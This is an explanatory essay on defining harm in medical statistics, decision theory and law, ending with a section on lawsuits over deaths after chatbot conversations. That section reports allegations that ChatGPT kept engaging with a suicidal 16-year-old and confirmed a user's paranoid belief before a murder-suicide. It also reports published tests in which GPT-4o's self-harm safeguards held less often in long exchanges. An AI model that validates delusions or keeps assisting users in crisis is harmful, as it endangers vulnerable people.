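The drug saves 49 men and kills 21. It kills no women and saves 28, of whom 19 choose the drug and 9 avoid it. Researchers could not learn any of this from the trial alone, because its results for men and women are nearly identical.

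The general formula comes from work by Jin Tian and Pearl in 2000. Part of it is a lower bound. K is at least P(y) − P(yₜ), where P(y) is the survival rate when people choose for themselves and P(yₜ) is the rate when everyone gets the drug. For the men, that is 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21. Tian and Pearl used the formula to advise an imaginary Mr B, who had survived without a drug and was thinking of taking it as a painkiller. Of the people who chose the drug, 0.2% had died, but his own risk could be as high as 3.1%.

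Exact answers are rare, and Mueller and Pearl adjusted the women's trial result by a tenth of a percentage point to get one. If 52% instead of 49% of men in the trial had survived with the drug, three of the men who avoid it would survive if they took it, and K would be between 18% and 21%.

The method also requires the trial and the survey to cover the same population, and each person to fare the same whether they chose the drug or a researcher assigned it. Mueller and Pearl concede that medical researchers rarely rely on this. Taking part in a trial creates fears and expectations that can affect how people respond, and trials recruit people by strict health criteria. If the volunteers were 10 percentage points less likely to survive than the people in the survey, the gap would appear in the subtraction as an effect of the drug.

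### Harm as a worse average

Dawid and Senn reject the whole approach and prefer a decision theory that does without counterfactuals. They call the approach "dangerously misguided", in words that Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, quote. Sarvet and Stensrud themselves promote neither side, but they give both notions a definition:

- *Counterfactual harm* occurs when a patient gets a treatment and is worse off than she herself would have been without it.
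- *Interventionist harm* occurs when a patient gets a treatment and people who share her relevant features do worse on average with it than without it.

The relevant features are those that someone has measured and for which we know which option is better on average. In the original trial, the treatment causes no interventionist harm, whatever the value of K. Once doctors can test for the gene, treating a carrier causes interventionist harm. An experiment can establish this kind of harm because it involves only averages, but whether a patient suffers it depends on which tests exist.

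Sarvet and Stensrud argue that doctors already work with something like the second notion. A doctor who prescribes a new drug that did as well as the old one in trials has met the standard of care, even if some of her patients who would have lived on the old drug die on the new one. If meeting that standard is all "do no harm" requires, the oath can't be about counterfactual harm. But one could equally say she harmed those patients without doing anything wrong, as a surgeon does when a well-planned operation goes badly.

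Their second argument is about policy. Minimising deaths loses the fewest people by definition, so a policymaker who also tries to avoid counterfactual harm will usually lose more. That policymaker can never show that the extra deaths spared anyone harm, because nobody can identify the people who were spared. This is a serious objection to regulators using such a rule, but it doesn't show that counterfactual harm doesn't exist.

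### When the two definitions agree

To see when they recommend the same decision, give a score of 1 for each patient saved and −w for each patient killed, and let treatment make no difference to anyone else. Treating everybody then scores S − wK. Since S = 0.3 + K, that equals:

0.3 − (w − 1)K

If w is 1, the unknown K drops out and the score is simply the gain in survival. Sarvet and Stensrud give the general condition, which earlier authors named *gain equality*. Writing δ for what one gains by treating a patient of a given kind, it is:

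δ(killed) + δ(saved) = δ(lives either way) + δ(dies either way)

When this condition holds, trial results determine the best decision, even for somebody who cares about counterfactual harm. If the treatment affects only the patients it kills or saves, the condition means that killing one patient counts exactly as much as saving one, so it fails for anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save.

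The decisions can still coincide. In this trial, treatment scores above zero for every possible K as long as w is below 2.5. With w = 3, the score lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and the chooser needs a further rule. If she goes by the worst case, she withholds the treatment. If she minimises her maximum possible regret, she gives it, because treating can be at most 0.1 worse than withholding, while withholding can be 0.3 worse than treating. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that choosing this rule is an extra subjective step that someone who looks only at averages never has to take.

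Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) reports that Mueller and Pearl, replying in a commentary, insisted that counterfactual reasoning is vital for good decisions and gave the men in their example as proof. The drug helps men on average, so an interventionist would apparently give it to all of them and never notice that it kills 21%.

Sarvet and Stensrud answered that the comparison was unfair, because only the counterfactual side had used the survey. An interventionist can use the survey too, by treating each man's intention as one of his features. The drug raises survival from 0 to 70% among men who would choose it, and lowers survival from 70% to 0 among those who would avoid it. The interventionist therefore also finds the harm and knows whom to protect. An experiment could check these figures by asking each man what he would choose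 before assigning him to a group. The best policy for the men is to let them choose, since 70% then survive.

They then proved that this follows from a general rule. If the trial and the survey can properly be combined, the data establish that K is above zero if and only if they establish that treatment raises the death rate among those who would choose it or among those who would avoid it. The trial alone establishes that K is above zero if and only if it establishes that treatment raises the death rate in the trial as a whole.

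This result is about *detecting* harm and doesn't imply that both sides will choose the same treatment. In the trial with 50% and 80% survival, neither side detects any harm, but someone with w = 3 who goes by the worst case withholds the treatment and an interventionist gives it. The two sides can disagree even when K is known. Suppose a man arrives unconscious and nobody knows whether he would have wanted the drug. The interventionist gives it because 49% is better than 21%. Someone who counts killing as more than 49/21, or about 2.3 times, as bad as failing to save withholds it. The rejoinder claims equivalent decisions only in "uncontroversial settings", which presumably exclude disputes about the weight of killing.

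### Which losses a trial can compare

Benedikt Koch and Kosuke Imai found the exact boundary between what such data can and can't settle. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, they consider any loss, or negative score, that depends on the decision d and on all of a person's potential outcomes y, as well as her recorded features x. They assume that people with the same features got each option as if at random, and that each option had some chance of being used. The data then determine which of any two policies has the lower expected loss, and by how much, if and only if the loss has the form:

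ℓ(d; y, x) = ϖ(y, x) + Σ ω_k(d, y_k, x)

The sum runs over the options k, and y_k is the outcome under option k. Each ω may depend on the decision and on only one potential outcome. The term ϖ may combine the outcomes in any way but must not depend on the decision, so it cancels when we compare two policies. Koch and Imai call such a loss *additive*.

A penalty for killing patients is not additive. Let y₁ be 1 if the patient lives with treatment and y₀ be 1 if she lives without it. The penalty applies when the doctor treats and y₀(1 − y₁) = 1, which multiplies the two outcomes together. Now add an equal penalty for withholding treatment from a patient it would have saved. The difference between treating and withholding becomes

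y₀(1 − y₁) − (1 − y₀)y₁ = y₀ − y₁

and the products have cancelled. This is gain equality again, for the simplest case.

With only two options, every additive loss ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss that depends only on what actually happened. Suppose the judge chooses between release and supervision, and we penalise her for each person she supervises who would have committed no crime if released. Rewarding her instead for each person she releases who commits no crime gives the same ranking, even though the two rules sound like different notions of harm.

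The equivalence can fail when there are three options. If the judge can also detain people, and needlessly detaining someone is worse than needlessly supervising her, a single reward for successful releases cannot represent both penalties. Koch and Imai say the additive loss also accounts for the *difficulty* of a decision, so a judge who prevents a crime deserves more credit if milder measures would have failed. The counterfactual approach can therefore represent something that ordinary losses can't and that trials can measure. But this doesn't include the harm most people worry about, a death that the treatment caused.

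The one exception is that every counterfactual loss becomes additive if outcomes are either good or bad and each option in a fixed order does at least as well for every person as the one before it. For the treatment, this means assuming that it kills nobody who would have lived without it.

### Is there a number to find?

So far K has been a definite number that we can't determine from the data. Pitcovski and Peet (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value* that if physics is chancy, there may be no definite answer for any individual. On the standard view, "if I had let go of the ball, it would have fallen" is true only if the ball falls in *all* the closest situations where I let go. Under some interpretations of quantum mechanics, there is a tiny chance that the ball would stay in the air. A situation where it does so breaks no law and matches the actual past, so it is as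 close as the others, and the sentence is not true.

The same reasoning applies to harm. A man dies at 20. In most of the closest situations where he lives, the rest of his life is worth 2, 4 or 6 units to him. In a few, a quantum fluctuation damages his brain and leaves him in agony, at −10. His death is between a loss of 6 and a gain of 10, so it isn't determinately a harm. The same would be true of almost every event. Not all interpretations of quantum mechanics are chancy, but Pitcovski and Peet reply that a theory of harm should not depend on which is right, since a genocide in a chancy universe would still harm its victims.

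Philosophers defend ordinary counterfactuals in three main ways. Some say that one situation is closest as a brute fact, some that the ball need only fall in most of the close situations, and some that freakish situations are further away. Each would restore the verdict that dying at 20 is usually a harm. Pitcovski and Peet object that all three go wrong when the *actual* world is the freakish one.

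Suppose a woman's life is heading for a total value of −100, and a process begins that would raise it to 150. An event stops the process but makes possible an extremely improbable piece of luck, and her life ends up at 200. The event benefited her by 50, since she would otherwise have had 150. If the event had not happened, she would have had 150. In the situations closest to that one where the event does occur, the luck is missing and she has −100, so the event's not happening would have benefited her by 250. The worse outcome therefore comes with the larger benefit. Averaging over all the chances doesn't help, because luck that improbable barely changes the average. Each benefit has its own baseline, so the amounts can't be compared, which is the same problem Carlson found with the two dartboards. Pitcovski and Peet think rejecting the counterfactual account looks like the best option,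 but they see no other account that explains why death is bad for the person who dies.

In a paper whose abstract LSE published, Wingårdh objects to the view that an event harms someone only if he would have been better off without it. He says earlier objections have limited force because they concern special cases, such as the two thieves. He argues that in most *standard* cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that he would not have been. The view then implies that it is not true that these victims were harmed, although they plainly were. He extends the argument to versions of the view that ask what would have happened without some state of affairs that the event caused.

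*Some Acts Really Harm* comes closest to a defence, but it responds to Norcross rather than Wingårdh. Norcross claims that there are no fundamental facts about which acts harm whom. The paper defends the view that many such facts are perfectly secure, or at least that Norcross has not made them less so. This qualification leaves room for Wingårdh's objection that a baseline may give no answer even when it does not shift with the conversation.

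A statistician could respond by replacing what would have happened with the *chance* of its happening. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, work out what follows if some chance remains even after we account for every cause. In their models, the chance that the treatment kills a patient who would have lived is her chance of dying with it multiplied by her chance of living without it. If all patients in the trial were alike, this would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. But they may differ in ways nobody has recorded, so the range is still 0 to 20%.

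However, if survival is a matter of chance, we can make new assumptions. Suppose every patient, however fully we describe her, has between a 10% and a 90% chance of surviving with the treatment, and a chance in the same range without it. By Watson and Beckers's method, K must then lie between 6% and 14%. This range holds even if Wingårdh's argument is right, because it doesn't require a fact about whether any patient would have lived. For the same reason, K here is an average of chances rather than a count of people the treatment killed.

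## Whether avoiding harm is coherent: Russian roulette and three tuberculosis treatments

Someone who counts a death caused by treatment as worse than a death from going untreated will sometimes choose the option with the lower survival rate. Some statisticians also think that nobody can follow such a rule consistently.

### Two revolvers

A man has to play one round of Russian roulette. His revolver has six chambers and one bullet, so he will die with probability 1/6. He can switch to a revolver with seven chambers and one bullet, which would reduce that probability to 1/7. It seems obvious that he should switch.

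Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, apply an asymmetric version of "first, do no harm" to a player's choice between keeping one gun and switching to another. He scores 1 for keeping the first gun if it spares him and the second would have killed him. He scores 1/2 for switching if the second gun spares him and the first would have killed him. Every other outcome scores 0. They treat the two guns as independent, so the probabilities multiply.

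| With six chambers | With seven chambers | Probability | Score for keeping | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | 1 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 | 0 |

On average, switching scores 1/2 × 6/42 = 3/42 and keeping the first gun scores 5/42. The difference is −1/21, so he should keep the deadlier gun.

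By the same rule, he would refuse a ten-chamber revolver, which would cut his risk of death from about 17% to 10%. He would switch only for a gun with at least 12 chambers. His choice also depends on which gun he starts with. If he already had the seven-chamber revolver, and the rule gave extra weight to deaths caused by giving it up, he would keep it.

It also matters whether the two guns' outcomes are independent. Let K be the probability that the second gun would kill him and the first would not. Switching to the second gun saves him with probability K + 1/42, so its advantage is (K + 1/42)/2 − K = 1/84 − K/2. This is positive only if K is below 1/42, but K is 5/42 if the outcomes are independent. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also treats such outcomes as independent and calls this part of Gelman and Mikhaeil's argument crucial.

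Gelman and Mikhaeil avoid the result by dropping the assumption that there is a fixed fact about whether each gun would kill him. If he instead has a 5/6 chance of surviving the first gun and a 6/7 chance of surviving the second, switching to the second improves his chances by 1/42, which scores +1/84 at half weight. They conclude that one can have fixed potential outcomes or an asymmetric utility, but not both.

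### Round in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe a problem that arises even when harms and benefits have equal weight. In their hypothetical case, a patient with latent tuberculosis has six possible outcomes, ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best). They use the rank as the patient's utility.

| Treatment | Worse outcome (rank) | Better outcome (rank) | Average utility |
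|---|---|---|---|
| None | Death within a year (1): 1/6 | Latent tuberculosis (4): 5/6 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics (2): 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5): 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (3): 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6): 1/6 | 3.5 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm at least 1/3 and at most 1/2 of patients. The upper bound holds because patients whom the drugs cure are better off than they would have been untreated, so only the half who develop resistant tuberculosis can be worse off. The lower bound holds because no more than 1/6 of patients would have died untreated.

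Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones can harm a patient only if the strong ones would have cured her. This again limits the share of patients harmed to between 1/3 and 1/2.

With weak antibiotics, 5/6 of patients end up at rank 3, and 5/6 would have been at rank 4 without treatment. At least 2/3 and at most 5/6 of all patients belong to both groups, and the weak antibiotics harm all of them.

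Suppose doctors switch whenever a new treatment benefits at least as many patients as it harms. They move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and by the same rule they should then go back to no treatment. Even complete knowledge of the patients would not prevent this. The next table adapts an example from Sawant and Stensrud's appendix, with one outcome corrected to fit their probabilities.

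| Patients out of six | Rank untreated | Rank on strong antibiotics | Rank on weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each switch helps four of the six patients and harms two, including the switch from weak antibiotics back to no treatment.

The cycle is possible because the baseline moves. Doctors first compare strong antibiotics with no treatment, but once they adopt strong antibiotics, those become the baseline for judging weak ones. Over the full cycle, each patient in the table gains one rank on two switches and loses two ranks on the third, so her gains and losses cancel out. But anyone who only counts patients finds twice as many winners as losers at every switch.

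A fixed baseline breaks the cycle, but whichever option we choose as the default then ranks first. Suppose the default is no treatment, and we subtract λ times the expected harm, as in the harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues. For the six patients, no treatment scores 3.5 and each antibiotic treatment scores 3.5 − 2λ/3. If strong antibiotics are the default instead, they come first by the same margin.

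Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead, which is the interventionist notion of harm. Averages are single numbers, so ranking treatments by them cannot produce a circle, and here all three averages are equal. But the averages depend on the utilities, so someone still has to decide how much worse death is than resistant tuberculosis. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed.

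### Outcomes that include what would have happened

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published four axioms for preferences among gambles:

- *Completeness*: you can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity*: if you like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, you like A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A when both are mixed with the same chance of some third gamble.
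- *Continuity*: if you prefer A to B and B to C, some mixtures of A and C are better than B and others are worse.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if she were maximising an expected utility. Someone who violates transitivity may become a *money pump*, paying a little for each exchange in a series that ends with the option she started with. Gelman and Mikhaeil claim that asymmetric utilities violate these axioms, and the tuberculosis cycle violates transitivity.

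Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that this depends on what we count as an outcome. If the only outcomes are living and dying, the critics are right. Koch and colleagues instead define an outcome as the choice together with what would have happened under each option. Dying on a drug when you would have died anyway is then a different outcome from dying on it when you would otherwise have lived. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also applies to these fuller outcomes, so someone who maximises an expected asymmetric utility satisfies all four axioms.

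The cycle also disappears, because "strong antibiotics when the alternative was nothing" and "strong antibiotics when the alternative was weak ones" are now different items. If a treatment scores 1 whenever it leaves a patient better off than the alternative would have, then among the six patients the winner of each comparison scores 2/3 and the loser 1/3. The three winners tie for first and the three losers tie for last, so the ranking of the six items is consistent.

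To recover ordinary utilities, Koch and colleagues add a fifth axiom, under which unrealised outcomes don't matter. Someone who accepts this axiom is indifferent between two towns where the same drug gives similar patients the same survival rate, even if the drug killed everyone who died in one town and nobody in the other. The real disagreement between critics and defenders of counterfactual harm is over this axiom, which only the critics accept. A weaker axiom allows unrealised outcomes to matter, but not how one person's outcomes are related to each other. It leads to the additive utilities whose averages trials can measure.

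Some evidence suggests that people care about unrealised outcomes. Koch and colleagues cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with each probability divided by four, so no utility that depends only on the money fits both choices. A utility that includes regret can fit both, because someone who gambles on the first pair and loses has given up a sure $3,000. But evidence about what people do doesn't test the critics' claims about what it is rational to do.

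### Menus and contexts

People can choose between treatments, but they can't choose what would have happened otherwise. Koch and colleagues describe two ways, which they call *projections*, to turn preferences over the fuller outcomes into choices between treatments.

The *menu-dependent* projection compares each treatment only with the others on offer at the time. Sawant and Stensrud use it in their argument, since they treat each comparison as a separate trial. Koch and colleagues agree that this projection can produce cycles.

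The *context-dependent* projection compares each treatment with a full list of treatments, including those not currently on offer. Every treatment gets a single score, so there can be no cycle. Suppose that, for each patient, a treatment gets one point for every rival that would have left that patient worse off. Among the six patients, every treatment gets 6 points, so all three tie. But before anyone invented weak antibiotics, strong ones would have beaten no treatment by 4 points to 2. The invention turns that win into a tie, even in a hospital that cannot obtain the new drug. Koch and colleagues give a similar example, and show that this projection can also violate independence when we look only at realised outcomes.

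The proof therefore doesn't show that everyone is safe from the money pump. A patient who chooses by the menu-dependent projection might pay a small fee to move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, another to move to weak ones, and a third to return to no treatment. Her preferences over the fuller outcomes satisfy every axiom, but she has paid three fees to end up where she started. She can avoid this by considering all three treatments from the start, but then unavailable treatments can affect her choice.

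### The same numbers in a courtroom

Koch and colleagues also argue that keeping the deadlier gun seems absurd only because the example is about Russian roulette. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release an arrestee or impose cash bail, which may keep him in jail until trial. Without bail, 5/6 of arrestees avoid being rearrested for a new crime before trial. With bail, 6/7 do. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge who gives more weight to the harm of state coercion than to its benefits could reasonably prefer release. Gelman and Mikhaeil concede that keeping the deadlier option might also make sense when treating a snakebite.

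The bail example is weaker than it looks, because release can also be the better choice under an ordinary utility, which doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. Bail burdens everyone who has to pay it or wait in jail, whatever they would have done if released. If that burden counts for more than 1/42 of a prevented rearrest, release has the higher average utility. Independence is also doubtful, because the same person's habits and circumstances affect both outcomes, and if bail causes a rearrest in fewer than 1 in 42 cases, bail is the better choice under the asymmetric utility.

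### Averaging first

Koch and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting Gelman and Mikhaeil's own solution, which replaces each potential outcome with a probability before applying the utility.

One is that the method doesn't give a unique answer. The original utility covers only life (1) and death (0), and many formulas that agree on those two values disagree about the probabilities in between. Write y₀ and y₁ for the outcomes with the six-chamber and seven-chamber guns. The advantage of switching can be written as "1/2 if y₁ is larger, −1 if y₀ is larger, otherwise 0", or as

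½(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁)

With survival chances of 5/6 and 6/7, the first version gives +1/2 and the second gives −1/21. Gelman and Mikhaeil's figure of +1/84 comes from a third version.

They also point out that, under mild conditions, the solution removes the asymmetry it was meant to preserve. When there are only two options, averaging first always gives the same choice as some utility function that ignores unrealised outcomes. In the roulette example, the man picks the gun with the better survival rate.

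Their last objection is that averaging first can violate independence. Suppose a drug saves 40% of the people in a town and kills the other 60%, who would have lived without it. Survival is 60% without the drug and 40% with it, so giving everyone the drug scores 0. It also scores 0 in a town where it kills everybody. By the independence axiom, giving everyone the drug should count as better in the first town than in the second.

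Mikhaeil gives a partial answer in an exchange with Ang Yu on Gelman's blog (2026), where he separates the chance in one person's outcome from differences between people. If the 40% and the 60% are different kinds of people, we can score each person first and then average, which gives 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 for the first town. This method satisfies independence, but we need to know how much of the variation comes from chance and how much from differences between people. That is easy to work out for revolvers, but we can't work it out for a drug from survival rates alone.

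### Refusing the better odds

Koch and colleagues show that a person can consistently prefer a lower chance of survival to avoid causing deaths. They leave open whether she should, and say that statisticians should not prescribe utilities. In a blog post about their paper (May 2026), Gelman wrote that he didn't see the appeal of utilities based on counterfactuals. In a later post, *Problems with the "Do no harm" principle in the presence of uncertainty* (2026), he sided with Sawant and Stensrud. He accepts that such utilities make sense psychologically, but does not accept them as a standard for institutional decisions. The later post does not discuss the axioms.

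In an earlier version of Koch and colleagues' paper, a physician who prefers standard care took the place of the judge. Mikhaeil (2026), in *The Application Matters*, answered that medical ethics gives little support for this preference. The maxim "first, do no harm" is not part of the Hippocratic Oath, and the physician Louis Lasagna warned that following it literally would deny everyone important treatment. The Hippocratic writings do contain a related instruction to doctors, "to help, or at least to do no harm", which Mikhaeil reads as a commitment to respect each patient rather than a formula for choosing treatments. He thinks the patient should help weigh the risks according to her own values.

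A patient therefore has more freedom than a regulator. She can prefer the risk of dying from her disease to the risk of dying from the drug, even at somewhat worse odds, because the decision concerns her own life and violates no axiom. A regulator decides for people who may not share that preference. If patients face the same odds as the man with the revolvers, and nobody can identify those whom the new treatment would kill, every patient is more likely to survive with it. A regulator who refuses it to spare those people worsens their odds too.

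## Harm through other people's choices: the shooter and the torturer

People often change their plans in response to what others do, so an act can affect a victim by changing somebody else's decision. A definition of harm has to specify whether such effects count as harm. Richens and colleagues test their definition on two stories of this kind.

In one story, Bob is in a marketplace with $2. Alice, a thief, notices that Eve, a better thief, is also stalking him. Alice moves first and steals $1. Eve was going to take both dollars, but she can't rob someone already on his guard, so she gives up. In the other story, Eve has captured Bob and intends to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her but has a clear line of sight to Bob, and she shoots him before the torture begins, killing him painlessly.

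In both stories Bob ends up better off than if Alice had done nothing. Yet most people think she harmed him by stealing the dollar, and many deny that she harmed him by shooting him.

### Two routes to Bob

Let E be 1 if Eve is there, A be 1 if Alice acts, and T be 1 if Eve carries out her plan. Bob's outcome Y is 2 if neither woman touches him, 1 if Alice does and 0 if Eve does. With one intermediate variable left out, the equations for both stories are:

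- A := E
- T := E × (1 − A)
- Y := A + 2 × (1 − A) × (1 − T)

Alice's act affects Bob directly, and it also affects him by stopping Eve. *Path-specific harm* is harm counted only along chosen routes from act to outcome. To calculate it, we switch the act to the default action as usual, but only the chosen routes carry the change. Along every other route, the variables respond as if the act were still what it actually was. In the notation used earlier for the formula of Richens and colleagues:

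h_g = Σ P(Y_{d,g} = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(d, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here g is the set of routes that count, and Y_{d,g} is the outcome when the default action d operates only along those routes. In the actual case, E = 1, A = 1, T = 0 and Y = 1. The default is that Alice does nothing.

| Routes that count | Does Eve carry out her plan? | Bob's outcome if Alice does nothing | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
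| Both | Yes | 0 | max{0, 0 − 1} = 0 |
| Only the direct one | No, as in the actual case | 2 | max{0, 2 − 1} = 1 |

These numbers are the same for the theft and the shooting. Richens and colleagues call the harm along all routes the *total harm* and the harm along the direct route the *direct harm*. They judge the theft by its direct harm, which is 1, and the shooting by its total harm, which is 0. This gives the intuitive verdict in both cases.

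Mara's theft of Bob's wallet works the same way. If she had left him alone, Nick would have taken the $100, so the total harm is zero. If we exclude the effect of her choice on Nick's, Nick doesn't steal and Bob keeps his money, so the direct harm is $100. The same reasoning applies when a sympathetic colleague gives the victim of a theft the sum that was stolen. If we exclude the theft's effect on the colleague, the direct harm is the whole amount stolen.

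### Who chooses the routes?

Richens and colleagues justify using total harm for the shooting by pointing out that Alice fired because of what Eve was about to do. But the equation A := E holds in both stories, and the thief also acted when she did because of Eve. The difference is Alice's aim. If she had hated Bob, known nothing about Eve and shot him for revenge, many people would say that she harmed him, although he would suffer the same death and escape the same torture. If we switch to direct harm to get that verdict, the amount of harm depends on her motive. Klocksiem accepted something similar for the man who breaks a victim's legs, but making harm depend on motive makes it harder to distinguish from wrongdoing.

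Beckers and colleagues object to letting the modeller choose the routes, because she can then tailor the verdict. With suitable routes, she can get the same effect that their own definition achieves by holding facts fixed.

Richens and colleagues reply that total and direct harm measure different things, as total and direct treatment effects do in medicine. Suppose that 80% of patients survive with a treatment and 50% without it, but doctors in a trial give untreated patients extra care, which raises their survival to 75%. Assigning a patient to treatment improves her chance of survival by 5 percentage points in total, while the treatment's direct benefit, excluding the effect of the extra care, is 30 points. Both figures are correct, and the definition of a treatment effect doesn't determine which one a researcher needs.

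This is a good reply for anyone who can report both numbers. But a machine that subtracts a penalty for harm needs one number, so someone has to choose which routes to count before the machine acts. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that may bomb one of two neighbouring camps, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. If the default is to do nothing, the total harm to them is zero, because the rebels would have killed them anyway. A designer who wants the drone to count this harm must exclude the route through the rebels or choose a different default, such as bombing the right camp.

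Changing the default instead of the routes helps with omissions. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Eve robs Bob, which she would have been afraid to do if he had been holding a golf club. Alice, not knowing Eve's plan, had kept her clubs. If Alice's default is to keep them, she does no harm along any route. Beckers and colleagues have to set Bob's default utility above that of being robbed, or Eve wouldn't count as harming him either. But their definition then implies that Alice harmed him too, because Eve wouldn't have robbed him if Alice had given him a club.

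### Voluntary acts and foreseeable ones

Lawyers have long needed a rule for injuries that come about through someone else's decision. The defendant's conduct is usually a but-for cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it, but the same is true of the attacker's birth. American courts therefore also require the conduct to be a *proximate cause*, which means that it is connected closely enough to the injury to justify holding the defendant liable.

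H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of where causal connections end in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that a later act normally breaks the causal chain if it is free, deliberate and informed, and the person doing it means to exploit the situation. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. He has caused the forest fire if an ordinary breeze spreads the flames, but if they are dying down and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused it. An act under threat, or by someone who doesn't understand what he is doing, doesn't break the chain. Hart and Honoré also recognised that a person can be liable for persuading someone to do harm or giving him the opportunity, but they distinguished both from causing the harm.

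If we used their rule to choose routes, we would exclude the route through Eve in both stories, because she acts freely in each. Alice would then harm Bob by shooting him as well as by robbing him.

Many courts rely more on foreseeability. On this approach, even a crime need not break the chain of causation if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that ignores a broken lock can be liable when a burglar enters through that door and attacks a guest. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain, but made exceptions if the defendant had a special duty to protect the person, as a hospital or prison does, or had caused a mental condition that took away the person's control.

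### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they argue mainly from the company's design decisions. They allege that OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm until May 2024, when new rules required it to offer support and crisis resources but not to "change or quit the conversation". They say that in February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and only told the system to take extra care. The earlier rule gives them a default action, and they compare ChatGPT's behavior with that of a system that would have urged Adam to seek help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion.

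To show that OpenAI could foresee the danger, they cite its published tests of GPT-4o, the model used in the conversations. It handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers sent one message, but 73.5% of the time in longer exchanges. On the day they sued, OpenAI also wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI published both the test results and this statement after Adam's death, so these are better evidence that the weakness existed than that the company knew about it in April.

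OpenAI answered in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also claimed that his own "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" had "directly and proximately" caused or contributed to the harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). OpenAI's terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

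OpenAI's point about Adam's history concerns the baseline, or what would have happened without ChatGPT. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but they don't prove it. Adam also described this history to ChatGPT, which helps his parents argue that his death was foreseeable. OpenAI's point about misuse concerns his choices, and depends on whether we define normal use by the company's terms or by what users actually do. Even under Hart and Honoré's rule, the act of a 16-year-old in a crisis may not be free and informed enough to break the causal chain. California juries can divide responsibility by percentages, so a court need not hold OpenAI either fully responsible or not responsible at all.

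Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued in federal court and hers in state court, and OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss his estate's suit. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. Although the same conversations led to both deaths, Adams died through her son's choice. OpenAI can't blame her for misusing ChatGPT, but it can argue that his decision to kill her broke the chain of causation.

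In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, filed another suit. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, OpenAI can't use the argument it made about Adam's history, although the investigation may have missed a cause. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and his mother complains that it never warned her. Like the complaint about the gardener, hers concerns an omission and depends on what OpenAI had a duty to do.

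Courts have not yet settled these questions. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old who died after using a different chatbot. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss a wrongful death claim and several others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

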